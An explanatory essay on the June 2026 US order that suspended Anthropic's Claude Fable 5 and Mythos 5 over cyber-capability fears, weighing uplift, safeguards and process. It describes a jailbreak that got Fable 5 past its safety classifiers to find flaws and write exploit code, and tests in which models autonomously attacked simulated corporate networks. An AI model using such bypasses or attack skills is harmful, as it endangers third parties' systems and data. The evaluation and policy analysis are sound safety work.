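# The national-security case for overriding a developer's release of a cyber-capable AI model

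## What is the argument, and what background does it need?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred the American AI company Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Officials feared that adversaries would use the models to break into computer systems. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It disputed the basis of the order, which the government lifted on 30 June.

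The episode is the main example so far of a more general argument. An AI model that is good at finding and repairing software flaws can also help people exploit them, and some officials believe this help can be dangerous enough to justify stopping a release over the developer's objections. Much of the disagreement stems from how closely repairing software resembles attacking it.

### Repairing a flaw and exploiting it

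A billing website might let customers retrieve invoices by number. If the programmer made the site check that a visitor has logged in but forgot to make it check that the invoice belongs to that visitor, any customer could read a stranger's invoice by changing the number in the request. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security.

An engineer who wants to repair the site reads the code, notices the gap and tests it by logging in as one test customer and requesting another's invoice. If the invoice comes back, the flaw is real. She adds the check, then repeats the request to confirm that the site now refuses it. A thief finds and tests the gap in the same way, then adds a loop of a few lines that requests every invoice from the live site by number and saves the answers. The single request is a "proof of concept", while the loop is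 an *exploit*, meaning working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack a system.

Publishing a fix can even help attackers, who can compare the corrected code with the old version to find the flaw, then look for sites that have not yet updated. Anthropic's researchers reported that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours, a job that used to take weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). A *zero-day* is a flaw with no patch for defenders to install yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about it.

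Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the research that prompted the June order, calls the engineer's work a "find, fix, and test loop" in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She argues that no developer can remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. She is plainly right about flaws like the missing invoice check, but the attacker's and engineer's work overlap less on harder targets. A memory error in a web browser may only crash the program. An attacker who wants control of the machine has to turn that crash into something usable and then combine it with other flaws, while an engineer can often write the fix without doing either. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this later work, from flaw to complete attack chain, is what concerned Anthropic most about Mythos Preview.

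Writing exploits is hard to separate cleanly from defensive work because the skills involved are *dual-use*, meaning useful for both protective and harmful purposes. Anthropic's security researchers say that they did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and that the same general improvements in coding and reasoning made it better at both patching and attacking. Professional testers also build exploits every day with the permission of the companies they test. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic wrote that legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorisation. A typed request seldom proves who sent it or what they are authorised to do.

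The importance of a dual-use skill depends on *uplift*, the increase in what a person or group can achieve because they have a given model. Almost any capable model helps a would-be attacker compared with having no tools at all, so a more informative measure is *marginal uplift*, which compares the model with the best tools the attacker could use instead. Anthropic illustrates the difference with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software. If someone had tricked a model into finding Log4Shell in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. The same behavior from the model would provide no marginal uplift today because every scanner detects the flaw.

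### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, named differently because their safeguards differ. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on sale to the public with strong safeguards, including safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies through a programme named Project Glasswing. At the launch, Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

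The public therefore had access to a model with those capabilities, and its safeguards kept users from reaching them. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. It can be narrow, unlocking one behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of them. In a footnote to its launch post, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. Someone with a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would have the equivalent of Mythos 5 for cybersecurity purposes.

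The government acted through an *export control*, a legal requirement to obtain a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. The law also covers "deemed exports", in which a foreign national receives controlled technology while in the United States, so the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that export rules have applied to software and source code for decades. The order was new in applying them to a model that stays on American servers while people use it over the internet.

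### The argument in four premises

No official has published the full reasoning behind the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic and officials' remarks to reporters nevertheless supply the parts of an argument with four premises:

1. The model gives adversaries real uplift.
2. Its safeguards will not reliably hold.
3. The resulting harm would be large, hard to undo and borne by third parties.
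4. Stopping access costs less than that harm.

Anthropic supplies much of the support for the uplift premise, at least for the underlying model. At the launch, it wrote that models of this class "pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors" and could make cyberattacks easier and cheaper. It also partly concedes the safeguards premise, since it suspects no provider can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, went further and judged Anthropic's first changes after the order insufficient.

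The government was concerned about at least two kinds of harm. In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain or use the models, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Fortune (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the response to Mythos largely because of the damage attacks using it might do to the global financial system. The billing website example shows why such harm is hard to undo. The site's owner can fix the security hole in an afternoon, but nobody can retrieve the copied invoices, and the customers whose details they contain had no part in deciding to release the model.

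The cost premise depends on the stop being short, because the cost of waiting grows with the delay, and officials gave differing accounts of what would end it. White House adviser David Sacks said that the issue "should be easily resolved" and that Anthropic had to act next, in a statement reproduced by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of the order, quoted another official as saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within weeks. A developer can work towards a repair of its own product, but it has no control over how fast federal agencies secure their systems.

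The four premises combine into a comparison. Let $p$ be the chance that adversaries get past the safeguards before the developer can stop them, $\Delta H$ the harm they would then do beyond what they could do with their next-best tools, and $C$ the whole cost of stopping access, including what defenders lose. The argument supports a stop when

$$p \cdot \Delta H > C.$$

The uplift premise implies that $\Delta H$ is greater than zero, and the harm premise implies that it is large. The safeguards premise implies that $p$ is not negligible, and the cost premise implies that $C$ is low. Nobody has good numbers for any of these quantities, so the inequality is useful mainly for identifying which quantity an objection disputes.

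### Commercial, process and factual objections

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its reply on the night of the order, mixes objections that need different answers.

Some of Anthropic's objections are commercial. Weeks after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, the company had to recall a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic added that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases across the industry. These are claims about $C$. They can all be true without defeating the case for the override, because a large enough expected harm outweighs even a ruinous cost to one firm. An official who answers that national security comes before revenue has at least given a relevant reply.

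Other objections are that Anthropic was given no reasons, no time and no review. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A source at the company said that officials telephoned that afternoon and allowed 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Sacks, on the government's side, disputes part of this. He says the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, but he did cite laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to the Bloomberg account in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned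 of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic therefore knew the category of risk but not the evidence for it.

An objection to the process does not refute any of the four premises, since an official can reach a correct decision by a bad procedure. Anthropic asks for a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, but does not deny that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The lack of published reasons is a separate problem because it prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether the premises are true.

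The factual objection is that the reported jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work on other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also reports that every model tested could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic is a party to the dispute, but Moussouris, whom Anthropic had shown the research, also judged the government's response out of proportion to it.

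If the objection is correct, $\Delta H$ for this jailbreak is close to zero, and so is the left-hand side of the comparison, no matter how easily the safeguards fail or how terrible cyberattacks may be. The objection is to the uplift premise, so an official who wants to answer it has to show that the uplift exists. Saying that security outweighs the developer's interests would assume the uplift that the developer denies.

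An administration official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. That claim concerns everything the underlying model can do, while Anthropic's tests concern what one jailbreak released, so the claim and the test results can both be true. The argument for the order must then be either that Amazon's finding was dangerous in itself, which Anthropic's tests contradict, or that it warned that someone would soon find a jailbreak reaching the model's stronger abilities. The second version is consistent with the tests, but it relies more on the safeguards premise, and a harmless bypass is weak evidence that a harmful one is close. Officials' public remarks leave it unclear which version they held.

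### Two senses of "broadly available"

The phrase "broadly available" causes confusion in this dispute because it can mean either that one model is open to a great many users or that many models have the same capability. Anthropic relied on both facts within a few lines of its June statement, writing that the capability in question was "widely available from other models" and then that Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users.

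Reach adds to the risk because more users means more people who might misuse the model or try to break its safeguards, and a technique that one of them publishes may work for the rest. It also makes withdrawal more expensive, which is why Anthropic brought it up. Duplication reduces what a restriction can achieve, because an attacker who loses Fable 5 can turn to another model with the same ability. So "it is broadly available" can be a reason to stop a release or a reason not to, depending on whether the speaker means reach or duplication. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, meant duplication when he said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." His remark could support either leaving Fable 5 alone or restricting its rivals as well.

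Reach and duplication also vary from one capability to the next. The simple flaw-finding in Amazon's report had both, if Anthropic's tests are sound. The advanced exploit-building that Anthropic claimed for Mythos 5 had little duplication in June 2026, and little reach as long as the safeguards on Fable 5 held. A universal jailbreak would have given that exploit-building the reach of a public product while few or no other models could match it. The case for stopping a release is strongest when a capability has wide reach and little duplication.

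## Why did the US government stop Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

Officials acted after Amazon told them that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Some officials had already lost confidence in Anthropic because of a dispute over which organisations could use an earlier version of Mythos. In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would obtain the models. Other officials, most of them anonymous, gave reporters further reasons, which do not all concern the same problem.

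### The dispute over who could use Mythos

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April through Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the first 12 partners were all American technology or financial firms, and that Anthropic then added some 40 US software companies in consultation with US security agencies. The White House described a 17 April meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Relations were then recovering from a separate fight with the Pentagon over military use of Anthropic's models.

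The first reported objection to wider access came less than two weeks later. On 29 April, an administration official told Bloomberg that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 companies and organisations, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The expansion would have brought the total to about 120, and officials objected over security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. They had some reason to worry about security, because outsiders had used information from a data breach to reach the restricted model without permission that same month, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

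Anthropic expanded the programme anyway. Some weeks before the June order, it gave the administration a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and officials approved it. Anthropic later told them that about 50 more had already received access. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* attributes this account to the Washington Post, which cited two anonymous White House officials. According to Kim's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (2026), which relays the Post's report, Anthropic did not identify the extra organisations for several days, and the administration began to consider export controls during the delay.

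On 2 June Anthropic announced access to Mythos for 150 more organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The approved 111 and the later 50 add up to 161, close to the 150 announced, so the announcement probably covered both groups.

One of the later additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that WIRED identified it as SK Telecom, the country's largest wireless carrier. SK Telecom denied the allegation, saying "there is no basis for considering our company to be linked with China". Its main rivals, KT and LG Uplus, also denied involvement.

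The public evidence against SK Telecom is thin. Tom's Hardware found that the carrier earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. It once held about 6.6% of the state-owned carrier China Unicom but sold the stake in 2009. The security concern is about SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy. But that doesn't explain why the reported demand concerned only the carrier, since the chipmaker SK hynix belongs to the same group and received Mythos access in the same expansion.

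Both sides agree that Anthropic cut the company off when asked, but they disagree about whether officials had to threaten Anthropic. The White House says it first threatened export controls over this episode, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), while a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic acted without that threat. WIRED's reporting supports Anthropic on this point.

Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes the Post's disclosure that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper. His ownership is relevant because the Post's story shifts attention from Amazon's tip to Anthropic's conduct. But Anthropic's side confirms that it removed a telecoms company at the government's request, so the Post's account has some basis.

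The June order was the first to apply export controls to AI models, so Anthropic seems to have needed no licence to add customers in May. If so, adding 50 without telling officials broke an understanding but no rule. The officials' annoyance is still understandable, because they were relying on Anthropic to know and report who had a model it considered too dangerous for the public, and the list they had approved turned out to be incomplete. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Post, write that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

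### Launch, warning and shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the date several times and that nobody objected. Anthropic later said it had received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. Neither of its two posts about the order mentions such an approval, although the first describes testing the safeguards with the US government in the weeks before launch. Both sides' accounts could be true if one part of the government cleared the release while the NSA argued against it.

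Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and a major supplier of its computing power. When Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards, they promptly told Anthropic. The government learned of the finding on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. They said Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers.

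Axios gives a less accidental account, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report and at least five other companies called senior officials by Friday morning. It is also unclear whether Amazon was testing Fable 5 on its own initiative. Nolan notes that Politico quoted an unnamed source as saying the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

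Amodei then held calls with the administration on Friday 12 June. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports that there were three calls with about six senior officials, including Bessent, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Amodei argued that the bypass worked only in a specific way and posed no serious threat. Bessent told him he was making the wrong decision.

At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned the company and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement would last "until further notice", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaching it, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned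 of curbs on top AI models*. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies the document as an "is-informed letter", which imposed the requirement on Anthropic alone. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through Anthropic, although its other models stayed online.

### Hours of talks or a 90-minute ultimatum

NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior White House official describing export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's side describes an ultimatum without warning, and the two accounts differ on several points.

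| Point in dispute | Officials and their allies | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| When talks began | Officials spent hours early on Friday asking Anthropic to pull the model (Axios). Efforts to persuade it lasted about 24 hours (NDTV). | The warning came with no earlier sign that the government saw a national-security threat (Herrera and Nolan). Amodei spoke to officials after hearing that controls were coming (Axios). |
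| Amodei's answer | He refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware). | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue (Axios). |
| What officials disclosed | They notified Anthropic of the jailbreak and asked for a remedy (Tom's Hardware). | They gave only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and no details in the letter (Anthropic). |

Some of these claims are compatible. The 90 minutes would have run out at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the letter arrived, so officials did not hold Anthropic strictly to the deadline. More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, and both sides may be counting conversations from that period. The 24-hour figure probably covers the whole episode from Jassy's warning onwards. The accounts directly conflict on whether officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before 1 p.m. on Friday, and no published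 call record or set of notes settles it.

The charge that Amodei refused covers both withdrawing Fable 5 and fixing it. The known facts support the officials on withdrawal, since the model was still on sale when the letter arrived. The evidence that he refused to fix it is much weaker. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was that "this is not a real issue", but a company can dispute how serious a flaw is and still agree to work on it. Anthropic also could not have finished the fix in an afternoon. It had to train a new classifier to block the technique, and announced the result 18 days later. By the time officials set a 90-minute deadline, Anthropic could only withdraw the model or leave it up.

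### The reasons officials gave

The risk of foreign military use has the strongest claim to be the official reason, because Lutnick put it in the letter. Press accounts of the letter seem to conflict. A Reuters report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, says he named that risk, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. He probably named the danger that the law covers but offered no facts to show that it was present.

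Officials most often cited the reported jailbreak as their reason, but they made stronger claims about it than Anthropic's description of the finding would support. An administration official told Axios that another company had jailbroken "Mythos", although Amazon was testing Fable 5. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote on X that the bypass defeated the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. He argued that any bypass that lets someone use a cyberweapon is serious. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which weaker models could also do.

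Sacks's post is the fullest public statement of the government's case by a named person, but it is partly second-hand. He began by saying he had talked to people inside and outside government, and introduced his account with "here is what I believe to be true".

According to Digital Today, the administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged that there was enough evidence. That review could in principle show which of the two descriptions is right. The NSA may have confirmed that the bypass worked, which Anthropic accepts, or it may have found that the bypass gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere, which Anthropic denies. Only the second finding would support the order, and outsiders cannot tell which one the NSA made without seeing the review.

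Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if, instead of dismissing the problem, Anthropic had moved to fix it or pause access. Officials complained that the company had failed to "honor" the president's 2 June executive order on AI and cybersecurity, but that order is voluntary and explicitly avoids a licensing regime. Another source suggested the dispute might end with an "attitude fix", after which everyone would feel safe.

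Remarks like these feed the suspicion that personal hostility drove the decision. Nolan reports that Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether it was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part. A more charitable reading is that a government unable to inspect a developer's safeguards itself has to rely on how the developer responds to warnings, and a dismissive answer is a reason to expect slow answers later. But this reasoning concerns whether to trust Anthropic more than how dangerous Fable 5 was.

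The claim about China is the least well supported. Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) relies on one unnamed source, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The article doesn't identify the group or explain how it got access or how the White House found out. It also raises the possibility of distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic replied that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

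The claims became stronger as others repeated them. Nolan, summarizing the Semafor report, wrote that the group had already used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered. Albergotti's Semafor article, at least in its updated form, supports only suspected access to Mythos.

Gizmodo takes the Post's later story as the explanation and identifies the South Korean carrier as the mysterious group. If that is right, the "access" was an account that Anthropic had granted and then closed before 12 June. That would be relevant to how carefully Anthropic vets its customers, but it would be a poor reason to shut down a public product days later. If Gizmodo is wrong, there was a separate intrusion, and none of these accounts includes the evidence for it.

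One official also told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems. An administration official said that any company's future model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration first, so that it could ensure the national-security apparatus was ready. On this view, the bypass mattered mainly because it came before the government was ready, and even a perfect repair by Anthropic would not by itself have justified a release.

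### How the dispute ended

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day. The talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access, which would include a joint framework for judging the severity of future jailbreaks. That day, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick that the order "raises important questions for the broader U.S. AI ecosystem" (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

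The government first eased the restrictions on Friday 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the safeguards were good enough for some "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He cited "significant progress" in daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. More than 100 US institutions qualified, and Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The State of AI, a small news site, reports that he kept the power to change the list at any time and to reimpose licensing.

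The government therefore let the model with fewer safeguards return before the one with more. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the capability. A hundred known American institutions are easier to watch than the general public, even when the public model refuses most dangerous requests. Lutnick's explanation fits this reading. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had assessed "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would end up with the wrong users.

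Lutnick withdrew the rest of the controls on Tuesday 30 June after an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that, in a letter seen by Reuters, he tied the decision to promises by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. He also wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" is a strong word here because the government's executive order on testing models had been voluntary.

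These grounds fit Sacks's account, in which a repair would resolve the issue, better than the claim that federal systems had to be hardened first. The timing could fit either account, since the official who mentioned hardening had expected it to take a few weeks.

Anthropic set out its side of the settlement the same day. It had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, at the cost of wrongly flagging more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It also made four commitments to the government:

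- **Early access.** For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, designated agencies can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
- **Information.** Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share its new safeguards so that the government can test them independently. Officials will also see its threat-intelligence reports before publication.
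- **Resources.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on government priorities and give government researchers a significant amount of computing power.
- **Standards.** Anthropic will work with the government and its competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard for evaluating and securing the most capable models.

Some of this formalises what Anthropic was already doing, since it had worked with US agencies on testing before release for nearly two years. Anthropic conceded more clearly on the classifier, where it repaired a bypass that it had told officials was not serious. It did not concede that the finding had been dangerous, and still described the behaviour involved as routine defensive work. The four commitments, as Anthropic words them, do not give the government a right to block a release, but Lutnick's letter of 26 June leaves some doubt about that. He wrote that Anthropic had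 agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, and did not explain what cooperation on releases would involve.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did say that about the old ones, it is harder to see why the government needed to withdraw the model. But strong safeguards can still have a specific weakness, and the public heard about the praise from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in repeating it.

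Fable 5 came back worldwide on Wednesday 1 July. Bove called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Lutnick had lifted its licence requirement too, but Anthropic restored the model only to the approved US organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government before extending access to its other domestic and international partners. In practice, officials kept some influence over who could use the model after giving up the legal power they had used in June.

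Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs the department's export-control bureau, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July that the order did not go through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). This is consistent with the report that the NSA examined Amazon's findings, because an agency can check evidence without reviewing the decision based on it. But it means that the calls with Treasury and White House officials on 12 June did not amount to a formal process in which other departments could test the case for the order. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) still objected that the government could restrict American models "based on non-public requirements at any time and with no notice".

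## How much do current models add to an attacker's abilities?

By late 2026 criminals and state-backed groups were using AI to carry out familiar kinds of attack faster and against more targets. The argument for the June order depends on how much more an attacker could do with the model behind Fable 5 than with the next-best one, and there is much less public evidence about that difference.

### Success rates, attempts and costs

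Marginal uplift is the attacker's chance of success with the model minus the chance with the best alternative. If an attacker succeeds in 5% of attempts with the model and 2% with the alternative, the uplift is three percentage points.

The total also depends on how many attempts attackers make, and a model can change that too. Let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the chances of success with the model and with the alternative, and $N_1$ and $N_0$ the number of attempts attackers make with each. The number of extra successes is

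$$N_1 s_1 - N_0 s_0.$$

Suppose a model saves enough labour for attackers to make 400 attempts instead of 100, and raises their success rate from 2% to 5%. They then succeed 20 times instead of twice. If the model saves the same labour but leaves the success rate at 2%, they still succeed eight times, six more than before. The harm term $\Delta H$ is roughly the number of extra successes multiplied by the average harm of each, so a model can increase it even if the uplift per attempt is zero.

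Cost limits how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt costs $10, a success costs $500 on average when 2% of attempts work and $200 when 5% do. Some targets will be worth attacking at $200 that were not at $500.

Researchers have three main ways to estimate how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. They can let the model attack a test network alone, which measures its skill but leaves out the person who would use it. They can run a trial that directly compares the success rates of people with and without the model, but this takes months, and developers release better models in the meantime. Or they can investigate real attacks, which show what attackers use AI for, though investigators can rarely tell how well the same attackers would have done without it.

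### Models working alone

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. The attack requires a model to carry out a long plan across several machines, which shorter hacking puzzles do not test.

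Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's test network, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, the gap between three and six could easily be due to chance. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a second test network involving industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI, like Anthropic's researchers, thinks such skills are increasingly a by-product of general progress, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in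 cyber attack tests*.

The June order covered Mythos 5, a successor to the model that AISI tested, and officials could reasonably expect it to do at least as well. But the tests were easier than real attacks. AISI gave the models initial access to a network that had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

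AISI also uses a set of self-contained hacking problems to measure how long a task models can handle. It estimates how long each problem takes a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

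The length of the tasks that models can complete is clearly increasing, but how fast is uncertain. Only six of AISI's problems take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set is too easy to show where the model would start to fail. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), so its results understate what the newest models can do. Task length also doesn't translate directly into uplift, because uplift depends on the attacker's skill. An expert who could already do a 12-hour job by hand mainly saves time by using a model that can do it, while a beginner gains the ability to do it at all.

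Newer results partly address the objection that AISI's networks were undefended. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results for Zero Energy, a harder network built with the American security company SpecterOps. It has automated protection on its machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. The models had to obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the fictional company's research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

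GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. This behaviour suggests the models can do some of the original research that used to require a skilled person.

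The test still favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He also said that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

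These results came five months after the government lifted the June order, and all three models were OpenAI's. They strengthen the general case that a new model can greatly increase attacking ability, but they are not evidence about what Mythos 5 could do in June.

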